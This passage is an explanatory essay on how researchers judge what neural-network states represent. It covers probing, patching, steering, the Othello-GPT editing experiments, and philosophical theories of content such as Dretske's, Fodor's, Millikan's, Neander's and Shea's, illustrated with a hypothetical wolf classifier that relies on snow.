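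A layer computes its activations from the text, so they can't carry more information about the text's language than the text does. They usually carry almost as much, because they preserve most of the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this point in 2020, and it means that a powerful enough probe could detect French text from almost any layer's activations, including the first's. Layers differ mainly in how easy the information is to extract.

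A large probe may also learn the task itself. For example, a probe for nouns could memorise which words are nouns, using the layer only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The language model never learned these labels, so the probe can predict them only by memorising.

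Suppose a large probe scores 97 per cent on nouns and 94 per cent on random yes-or-no labels. Because the gap is only three points, the probe could have got most of its noun score by memorising words. If a smaller probe scores 95 per cent on nouns and 65 per cent on the random labels, its result is more informative despite the lower noun score, because more of that score must come from information in the layer.

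Control tasks can't rule out a probe that works out the property from other information in the activation. Harding therefore suggests treating probes as stand-ins for the later layers. Nobody knows exactly how those layers decode an activation, so researchers should consider every probe that resembles a way they might plausibly decode it. In the later version of the paper, she proposes using only linear probes that are no larger than necessary, though she regards both limits as open to revision. Even a very simple probe shows only what information the later layers could use, so researchers have to change the activation to find out which information they use.

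### Removing a property

An ideal test of use would remove the information about Z, leave the rest of the activation alone, and check whether the output gets worse. To make this precise, Harding requires that, after the intervention, all plausible probes for Z be less certain than before and probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. She calls the second requirement the control condition.

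Iterative null-space projection is a common method for removing information about a property from a model's activations. It trains a linear probe to predict the property, then subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the probe's direction. It repeats both steps on the resulting activations until linear probes can no longer predict the property.

Harding argues that this can violate the control condition. Suppose the direction for French is still (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for legal text is (1, 0). If a French contract produces the activation (3, 4), the readings are 5 for French and 3 for legal text. This activation lies entirely along the French direction, so removing that direction leaves (0, 0), and both readings drop to zero. If the model then continues the contract badly, the researcher can't tell whether it was because the information about French was lost or the information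 about legal text. Some directions must overlap like this when a layer encodes more properties than it has dimensions, as in superposition.

The method can also remove too little. Ravfogel and colleagues, who developed it, showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover a property afterwards, so later layers might too. Harding still thinks the method gives coarse evidence of use. As a check, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed the same number of random directions to see whether this did as much damage. Harding also suggests a gentler alternative, which adjusts the activation gradually and penalises any change in the outputs of probes for other properties.

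### Patching in another activation

In patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us", where the correct verb is "waves". The researcher also runs it on "The men with the children … at us" and copies one layer's activation from that run into the original one. If the prediction changes from "waves" to "wave", the copied activation affected it. Since the two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, that difference is the obvious explanation for the change.

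Pairs that differ in only one property are rare outside simple examples like this. Harding adds that patching assumes the model represents the second sentence correctly, which the sentence's wording can't guarantee. The method is therefore poorly suited to diagnosing errors like the one about "waltzes". Patching shows what the model would do with the state from another input, which may differ from what it would do if the state were correct.

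Researchers often copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, hoping to isolate a single property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can produce an "interpretability illusion". Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for French texts and −1 for English ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every text, but later layers would make the model write French if it rose to 1. This layer therefore normally has no effect on which language the model writes.

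Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). The French activation, (1, 0), has a component of 0.71 along it, and the English activation, (−1, 0), has a component of −0.71. To give the English activation the French component, she adds (1, 1), which is 1.41 times the direction. The result is (0, 1), and the model writes French. The patch works because the direction combines the first number, which tracks the language but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but normally never changes. Patching only the second number does nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

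Makelov and colleagues found examples in real language models as well as in constructed cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how the directions were trained and evaluated. Despite this dispute, the arithmetic still holds, so a change in the output doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

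### Steering, and evidence for a particular content

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation without copying anything from another run. Yetman describes a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal strength, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. Strengthening a feature for brain sciences changed its answer about the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

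These results show that later layers respond to the features in a way that fits their contents. They are weaker evidence about normal use, because such a strong push can take the activation well outside its usual range. Milder interventions can fail for a different reason. Removing a state may have no effect because a second state does the same job, just as preventing a grease fire won't save a house that lightning sets alight at the same moment. Yetman points out that researchers can at least run the model again on the same input and test each state in turn.

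A drop in performance is weak evidence about what a state represents, because damage to a network can lower its performance whatever the damaged part represented. The output should change in the way we would expect if the state had the proposed content. If a direction encodes French, shifting the model's activations along it during an English text should produce French words, including words without accents. If it encodes accented letters, the shift should produce more of them in Spanish text too. The researcher should also check that a random shift of the same size has no such effect, and that probes for accented letters give about the same results after the shift along the French direction.

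Researchers can also use inputs that have only one of the two properties, such as French sentences with no accents. Probes for truth have failed such tests when researchers added negations to the sentences. If two properties almost always occur together in training, there may be no way to separate them. Harding accepts that in some such cases there is no fact about which of them the model represents.

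### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) carried out nearly all of this procedure on a small transformer, Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs across the board.

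The model received only lists of moves, such as "C5" followed by "E6", and learned to predict the next one. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. The input did not include the rules, which squares were next to each other, or the fact that there was a board. Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn which moves were legal but not which were good. On new games its top prediction was legal 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an untrained copy.

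To test for memorisation, they trained another copy of the model without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This withheld a quarter of the tree of possible games. The model's top prediction was still legal 99.98 per cent of the time. Even if every error came from games that began with C5, more than 99.9 per cent of its top predictions in those games would have been legal. A table of memorised games could not do this, so the researchers looked inside the model for a representation of the board.

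They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes did poorly, with an error of 20.4 per cent at the best layer of the trained model, compared with 26.7 per cent on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the trained model's best layer, but at least 25 per cent of the time on the random network.

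*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe might itself be calculating the board from the list of moves, since the moves determine the board. The comparison with the random network partly answers this concern, because the same kind of probe failed to calculate the board there. But it may have failed because a random network preserves the moves in a less usable form.

### Editing the board

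Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used the information the probes had found. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its original colour.

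If eight moves were legal on the edited board, they compared these with the model's eight most probable moves. Each illegal move among the model's eight counted as two errors, because it also meant that a legal move was missing. Scored against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

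They also edited the activations to match boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is probably the study's best evidence of use. No training game led to these boards, so the model can't have been recalling one that did. The result also partly meets Harding's control condition, because if changing one disc had badly disturbed the model's record of the others, many of its predictions would have been illegal on the new board.

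A related test measured how much changing each square affected the model's top prediction. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were almost always those that made the move legal. For a copy trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property, although the failure had suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. Linear probes for "mine" (a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is), "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes for black, white and empty on the same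 model.

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. If we write +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can add numbers from the activation but can't multiply them, so it fails to find black and white even if both numbers are easy to read. A nonlinear probe can combine them, so the original probes were probably doing part of the calculation themselves, although the model did track the board.

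The new directions also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction. The results were at least as good as those of the earlier method:

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
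| Flip a disc, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

They also found evidence of how the model computes these properties. Some attention components attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the model tracks "mine" and "yours". Attention components in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have used. A probe for whether a square is empty was 76.8 per cent accurate before these components and 98.9 per cent accurate after.

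*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the edits that the board state "causally determines the model's outputs". The edits show that the board state has a large effect, but it doesn't seem to be the only influence. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board state. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need every disc. Edits to the board state still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the board state alongside any shortcut.

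Yetman takes Othello-GPT to meet all four conditions, which seems right, and it arguably meets Harding's criteria too. When an activation is edited to misrepresent the board, the model predicts moves that are legal only on the false board. A misrepresentation that arises without an edit would be more convincing evidence. One might occur just after a player has had to pass, because the players stop alternating and the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the model's legal-move rate is 98.67 per cent after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall. If the model sometimes confuses "mine" and "yours" in these positions, correcting the confusion should make its predictions legal again.

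### What later work added

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer. In the eight-layer model, the probes' accuracy rises from 90.8 per cent after the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last few. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and high similarity between the features of different models. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than earlier studies provided. It shows that the finding isn't limited to one small network, but similarity between models doesn't show that any of them uses the features.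 The edits remain the better evidence of use.

*How High Is 0.6?* is about how much the probes' accuracy shows. Someone who recorded who played on each square, but never flipped a disc, would still get many squares right. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the model has worked out the flips. By this standard, the claim that the model tracks the board has the strongest support for the labels "mine" and "yours".

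Other work has examined the edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the model's layers to shared scratch paper, with several layers writing parts of the board while others already use them. This would explain why researchers can read the board from one layer but usually have to edit several to control the output. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) tests only edits that change which moves are legal, because a model that ignored any other edit could still pass.

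*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the method to transformers that learn several versions of the game. Directions for the same square could be similar in two versions and still affect the model differently, so the study uses a probe from one version to edit the model's representation of the board in another. It follows Nanda and colleagues in editing all eight layers at once, and cautions that this may be too strong an intervention.

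A successful edit can leave much of a model's behavior unexplained. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. Its activations contain a highly accurate map of those streets, and interventions show that the model uses the map to navigate. But the map doesn't fully account for how the model navigates, because making legal turns and heading towards a destination require different internal resources.

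## Deciding what a state represents from its causes and its function

Othello suits experiments on content because its rules are exact. When researchers flip a disc in a model's internal representation of the board, they know which moves should become legal. For most states, they have no exact rules to predict what a change should do. A state can carry information about several things that usually occur together, and an experiment can show that a model uses the state without showing which of them it represents. Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by asking what causes the state, what it is for, or both.

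### The disjunction problem and the problem of distance

According to the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too, the theory implies that the state represents "dog or horse", so someone who takes the horse for a dog hasn't made a mistake. This is the same disjunction problem that arose for image classifiers with the doctored panda. Its best-known version comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1984. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses it to argue that correlations alone can't show what an AI model's states represent.

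The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is Fido?" may cause someone who hears it to think of a dog, but that thought isn't about the question.

Causes also come in chains. A dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern sets off activity in the brain. Each link helps cause the brain activity, so a theory has to solve the problem of distance by explaining why that activity represents the dog and not the light or the pattern. Baker and colleagues describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. An image classifier has a similar chain, from the animal through the camera to the pixels.

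### A classifier that relies on snow

A hypothetical image classifier shows how the main theories differ. Its designers train it on 1,000 images, each labelled "wolf" or "other". One unit fires whenever an image contains snow, and the classifier answers "wolf" exactly when that unit fires.

| | Snow (unit fires) | No snow (unit silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 475 | 25 |
| Other animal | 25 | 475 |

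The classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 images correctly. The unit fires on 500 images, all of which show snow and 95 per cent of which show wolves. It carries one bit of information about snow and roughly 0.71 bits about wolves. Switching the unit on for a picture of a goat in a meadow makes the classifier answer "wolf". We would expect this if the unit represented wolves, but also if it represented snow and the later layers treated snow as a sign of wolves, so the intervention doesn't settle which it represents.

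### Theories based on causes

Fred Dretske's 1981 account started from information and held that a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain given the state. Whether it is certain depends on the background. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings it. Because a state can't indicate something false, Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires this function through learning or selection, and it misrepresents if it later fails to perform it.

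The unit indicates snow, because every image that activates it shows snow. It doesn't indicate wolves, because the chance of a wolf when it is active is only 95 per cent. Training can't have given it the function of indicating wolves if it never indicated them, so on Dretske's theory it represents snow. Its representation is then correct for the 25 other animals, and the error occurs later, when the classifier uses snow to produce the label "wolf".

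This result depends on very few images. Without the images of those 25 animals, the unit would have indicated wolves as well. If it had also fired on a single training image of white sand, it would have indicated only "snow or white sand". Features in real networks rarely respond with perfect consistency, so the strict theory would give many of them untidy contents like this one.

Dretske himself worried that a state's function might not settle whether it represents a distant thing or a nearby signal of that thing. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Indicating where the mud is and indicating the local magnetic field both seem to be part of the magnets' function, so the magnets have either misrepresented the mud's location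 or correctly indicated the field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signals matches the content. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves a fixed list. A trained network stops learning when its designers freeze its weights. A fixed set of pixel patterns then activates the unit, and Dretske's suggestion can't explain why the unit represents snow and not those patterns.

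Fodor's own answer, asymmetric dependence, doesn't appeal to history. Dogs and horses both cause the state, but horses cause it only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. On this view, the state represents dogs because its other causal links depend on the link with dogs, but not the reverse.

On this account, the classifier again represents snow. Wolves activate the unit only because they stand on snow. If snow no longer activated it, wolves wouldn't either, but snow activates it even though a wolf in a meadow doesn't. Historically, the dependence runs the other way, since the unit learned to respond to snow only because snow appeared with wolves in training. Fodor excludes this by requiring that the dependence hold at a single time. Without that requirement, his theory would wrongly imply that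 the salivation of Pavlov's dogs means "food", since a bell makes them salivate only because food did so first.

Asymmetric dependence deals with distance less well. Snow activates the unit only by producing certain pixels. If only one pixel pattern could activate the unit, the link with snow would depend on the link with that pattern, and the unit would represent the pattern. If many patterns can, as is more realistic, breaking the link with one leaves the others intact, so there may be no link on which all the rest depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports another objection, by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. A microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not the thing that state supposedly represents could, so almost no state would satisfy Fodor's condition. Such causes are routine in neural networks, because researchers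 can set a unit to any value.

### Theories based on function

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on the function a state acquired through selection or learning. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it, and teleosemantics treats misrepresentation in a similar way. Its defenders disagree about whether the function that matters is that of the parts that use a state or the parts that produce it.

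The standard example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly but can be a pellet. Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer of the frog's visual state, the system that uses it to catch prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the state represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food.

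In the classifier, the consumer is the part that turns the unit's activity into a label. Using the unit lowered the loss when the image showed a wolf and raised it when the image showed another animal. The unit therefore represents wolves, and its activations for the 25 other animals are errors. If the unit's inactivity represents "no wolf", its failures to activate for the 25 wolves without snow are errors too.

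Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about this. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things cause. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill every morning to see more red, which happens to keep them away from their predators, the snorf, in the valley below. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. But kimu that have never seen a snorf would run towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the result and asks how else a tortoise could represent food, given that it can't see whether something is nutritious. Pietroski's objection applies well to the classifier, because the label "wolf" would poorly predict which new images activate the unit.

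Karen Neander determines what a state represents by looking at the system that produces it. A visual system can have the function of producing a state in response to something only if it is sensitive to that thing. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so its state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog therefore represents the pellet correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand misrepresents the hand. On this account, the unit represents snow, because the layers that produce its activity are sensitive to snow and not to wolves. It would be in error if it fired in response to a white bedsheet.

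Neander adds a condition to deal with the problem of distance. The frog's visual system responds to light on the retina as well as to prey, but evolution favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to prey, not the other way round. The state therefore represents the prey and not the light. By the same reasoning, if a state responds to both certain pixels and snow, it represents snow, because training favoured the response to the pixels as a means of responding to snow. This is a better answer than Dretske's or Fodor's.

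Neander's theory is about what a state has the function of responding to. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier argues that it assigns different contents from a version on which a state represents what it has the function of varying with. The unit varies with wolves, though imperfectly, and this made it useful in training. So the second version could give the unit the content "wolf" even though wolves themselves don't affect it.

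### Shea and stabilised success

In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea allows a system to acquire functions by learning from feedback or by being designed for a task, as well as by evolving, as long as its internal states help it succeed reliably. To decide what a state represents, he looks for the correlation that most directly explains that success. The unit's correlation with snow helps the classifier only because snow tends to appear with wolves, so the unit probably represents wolves, and its responses to the 25 other animals are errors.

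More steps between the unit and the label could change this. If a later unit combined signs of snow, grey fur and pointed ears, the snow unit would contribute something different from the others. To explain how the combination succeeds, we would probably need to treat the snow unit's content as "snow". So on Shea's theory, what a feature represents depends especially on the circuit around it.

| Account | What fixes the content | Content of the unit | Are the 25 other animals errors? |
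|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the unit has the function of indicating | Snow | No |
| Fodor | The cause on which other causes depend | Snow, or perhaps pixels | No |
| Millikan | What had to be so for using the unit to help | Wolf | Yes |
| Neander | What the earlier layers have the function of responding to | Snow | No |
| Shea | The correlation that most directly explains success | Probably wolf | Yes |

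### What plays the part of selection in a network

Applying teleosemantics to a network requires a counterpart to natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose training, which they call a form of artificial selection. On this view, a weight's function is its role in lowering the loss. The analogy isn't exact, because evolution works on a population of organisms with random mutations, whereas training adjusts a single network in a direction calculated to lower its loss. But some philosophers count any process that keeps what works and discards the rest as selection, and training fits that description.

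The calculation for the classifier is short. Suppose it now gives a probability *p* of "wolf" whenever the unit fires. Its loss on the 500 snow images is

−475 ln p − 25 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 0.95. Each image of a wolf pushes the probability up, and each image of another animal pushes it down. Snow doesn't appear in the formula, which supports Millikan's view of what the unit is for. But training also adjusted the earlier layers, and it could do so only by changing how they respond to pixels, which is what matters to Neander. The training process therefore doesn't settle the dispute between them.

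The formula contains each image's label, not the animal it shows. If the people who labelled the images had called ten huskies wolves, firing on those huskies would have lowered the loss. On a strict reading of Millikan's theory, the unit might then represent "image that someone labelled a wolf". If the training set had no huskies, training would not favour "wolf" over "wolf or husky", so the disjunction problem would return for animals not in that set.

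The designers wanted to detect wolves, and that aim could rule out both readings. But content that comes from someone's intentions is borrowed, like the meaning of a stop sign. Fodor made a similar objection to Dretske's appeal to learning, which seemed to need a teacher who meant the pupil to learn "dog" and not "dog or fox". Borrowed content is good enough for an engineer counting the classifier's errors, but it's little help with states nobody planned, such as a feature that a researcher finds in a middle layer of a language model.

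Language models usually go through more than one kind of training, which complicates the question of their function. Pre-training favours probable continuations of a text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, suggests that fine-tuning also selects against outputs whose meaning is inappropriate. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a related proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that later training can give a model functions that concern the world, because it pushes the outputs to match the facts.

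A state's content could therefore change from one stage to the next. Evolution once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function. For this reason, some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a function. If the designers fine-tuned the classifier to find ski slopes, and the later layers used the same unit for this, the unit's content on Millikan's theory could change from "wolf" to "ski slope" even if the same inputs still activated it. On Neander's theory, the unit would still represent snow.

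### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would talk like Davidson and greet his friends, who would notice nothing wrong. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so on a theory that bases content on selection, his brain states aren't about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this kind of result arguably bad.

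Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman can't refute a theory of what representation really is. A liquid could look just like water without being H₂O, and it wouldn't be water even if everyone called it that. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, with a fuel gauge that doesn't move. We might call the gauge broken, but it never had the function of measuring fuel. This argument is persuasive about gauges but less so about Swampman, because many philosophers think he would be conscious, and it's hard to see how something could look red to him if none of his states had content. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures.

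A copy of a model's weights exists because of the original's training, and it can inherit functions from the original much as an animal inherits them from its ancestors. It is therefore not a Swampman, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson and that the resemblance is pure coincidence. The equivalent of Swampman would be weights that came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained model.

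Edited weights are a more practical problem. Suppose an engineer reconnects the snow unit by hand so that it produces the label "ski slope". The earlier layers haven't changed, so on Neander's theory the unit still represents snow. On Millikan's theory the answer is unclear, because the old consumer has gone and the new one has no record of success. On Shea's theory the unit could acquire a new content if feedback stabilised the new use, but a model with frozen weights doesn't learn from feedback. Engineers might keep the edited version because it works and discard versions that don't. This resembles selection, but it depends on what the engineers want, so defenders of teleosemantics can't use it to explain where content comes from in the first place.

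On historical theories, someone who has only a model's weights may lack evidence about what the model represents, because two identical files could have different histories. Fodor thought this counted against such theories. He argued that a difference in content can't help a scientist explain a system's behaviour if it makes no difference to what the system does. The usual reply is that biologists need history to classify a kidney that no longer works as a kidney. Both sides seem partly right about the classifier. We can predict its answers without knowing its training history, but we need some standard to call an answer a mistake, and its history is one source of such a standard.

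### Whether content stays indeterminate

Functional theories have their own version of the disjunction problem. Evolution favoured the frog's visual system because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this fed the frog, so the function alone doesn't determine whether the content is "small, dark, moving thing" or "food". Nicholas Agar combined the two descriptions into "small, dark, moving food". The equivalent content for the unit would be "wolf on snow". Its responses to the 25 other animals would then be errors, but its lack of response to the 25 wolves without snow would not.

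*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists many attempts to answer this objection and reports an apparent consensus that none is convincing. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, thinks more generally that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those we normally give to mental states.

Some philosophers accept the indeterminacy. Daniel Dennett thinks it is harmless in cases like the frog's, and David Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. Accepting it is reasonable for the snow unit, because we know what activates the unit, what the later layers do with it and why training kept it, and choosing between "snow" and "wolf" adds nothing about how the classifier works. The choice does determine which part of the classifier we count as mistaken when the answer is wrong.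 On Neander's theory the unit correctly represents snow and the error occurs in the later layers, whereas on Millikan's the unit itself is wrong.

Neander argues that the choice should depend on what a science needs to explain. Scientists who study vision assume that a visual system represents the surface of an object before anything hidden behind it, which favours her reading of the frog. But her theory covers only low-level, non-conceptual cognition, as Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. The theory may apply to an early layer of an image classifier, but it is a much weaker guide to a state that a language model uses to keep track of an argument.

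### Whether these theories presuppose representation

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu means states that are directed at something, that the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation. Wu argues that the major theories fail to explain how such states begin, because each at some point assumes a system that already has them.

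Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation, but objects that in teleosemantics, selection gives a state content only if something downstream uses the state in the right way. If "the right way" means as a guide to how things are, the theory presupposes the kind of use it was supposed to explain. Wu finds a similar assumption in Dretske's learning period and in the architecture Shea requires. The argument resembles Ramsey's complaint that a theory of content explains what a state is about but not why it is a representation.

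A defender of teleosemantics could describe the use in terms of numbers, causes and labels, without mentioning content. Before training, the classifier has random weights, and the unit's activity raises or lowers the score for "wolf" by an arbitrary amount. Training then strengthens the connection because doing so lowers the loss. Wu could reply that this explains how the unit encodes statistical regularities in the data, but leaves open whether the later layers are sensitive to what the unit is about. The classifier also seems to fail Wu's third condition. Nothing in the finished network registers that the 25 other animals were mistakes, because the loss that did so was part of the training program.

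The argument is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who says that training turned a network into a thinker. It is less of a problem for an interpreter who only wants to know what a state represents. Wu argues that the theories can't explain how representation originates, but doesn't claim that they are wrong about what existing representations mean. An interpreter with independent grounds for treating a state as a representation can still use its causes and function to decide whether it means "snow" or "wolf".

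### How to label a feature

Interpreters often label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. If someone looked at 20 random images that activated the snow unit, there would be a 36 per cent chance that all of them showed wolves, since each has a 95 per cent chance of showing one and 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. All 20 would also show snow, but an interpreter who expects a wolf detector could easily overlook the background. Images of goats on snow or wolves in forests, like the French sentences without accents, would expose the mistake. Images of white sand and bedsheets would then show whether the label "snow" is too narrow.

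Chance correlations are another reason to run such tests. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a property grows with the size of the model. An interpreter who searches a larger model for a wolf feature is therefore more likely to find one that correlates with wolves only by chance.

A single word may also be the wrong kind of label. Unlike "snow" or "wolf" alone, "fires on snow; the classifier uses it to answer 'wolf'" lets someone predict both which images activate the unit and what happens when it is switched on. Landau and Keren want claims about content to explain how a state contributes to a system's successes and failures. The activating inputs alone aren't enough for that, so an interpreter also has to follow the feature into later layers and find out, if she can, what training rewarded.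 When she calls a state mistaken, she should say by what standard, because the unit is wrong about the 25 other animals as a detector of wolves but not as a detector of snow.

The inputs that activate a feature may not show how the model uses it. For example, a feature that fires on stories about liars might look like a deception feature. Later layers might use it only to keep a character's lies consistent, or they might use it when the model itself gives a false answer. The same stories would activate it in either case.

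## Deciding what a state represents from similarity of structure

Causal and functional theories assign content to one state at a time, based on what produces it or what it is for. Some philosophers think that internal states instead get their content in much the way that dots on a map do. A dot stands for Toronto rather than Montreal only because of its position among the other dots, whose distances from one another correspond to the distances between cities.

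### Relations that mirror relations

A structural correspondence pairs each internal state with a thing represented, so that when two states stand in a certain relation, the two things stand in a corresponding one. The two relations can be of different kinds. For example, each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active at one location, and cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so strength of connection corresponds to closeness in space. Williams describes models of route planning in which the rat's brain runs this network "offline" and uses the connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

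Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this kind of match a second-order isomorphism in 1970. In their example, which Cowley, Lau and colleagues repeat in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), a mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

Robert Cummins (1996) distinguished a representation's content, which its structure determines, from its target, which is what the system uses it to represent on a given occasion. If someone uses an accurate map of Toronto to get around Montreal, the map's content is Toronto and its target is Montreal. Cummins explains error as a mismatch of this kind, though a theory still has to explain what determines the target. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie apply structural resemblance to neural networks and add that the system must be able to interpret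 it. Paul Churchland holds that a concept's content depends on its position relative to other points in activation space, so two networks can share a concept even if their layers differ in size. Nicholas Shea treats structural correspondence as one of two sources of content, alongside correlation.

Anders Søgaard argued in 2023 that structural correspondence could connect a language model's states to the world even if the model had seen only text. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already found some evidence of such a correspondence in 2021. They compared CIELAB, a coordinate system for colours, with the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two similar models, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that the activations for historical events in Llama 2 models are ordered by date along certain directions.

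### Newman's problem

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that science reveals only the structural properties of reality. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, places this view at the start of structural realism. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that Russell's view would leave science with almost nothing to discover. For any structure we choose, a collection with enough members has some relation with that structure, so learning that the world has a certain structure tells us only how many things it contains.

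The same problem arises for a model with four internal points that supposedly represent four cities. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match each point with a different city. If any relation among the cities counts, all 24 preserve the structure of the points, because for each matching we can define a relation that holds between two cities exactly when their points are close together. Such a relation would be gerrymandered, but Newman's argument works with gerrymandered relations too.

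The obvious remedy is to allow only relations that matter independently, such as distance. Suppose the cities form a square and the internal points do too. The first point can go with any of the four cities, and the point next to it with either of that city's two neighbours. Each of the other two points then has only one possible city, so 4 × 2 = 8 matchings keep all the distances. If the cities form a rectangle longer than it is wide, four matchings do. If all six distances between the cities differ, only one does.

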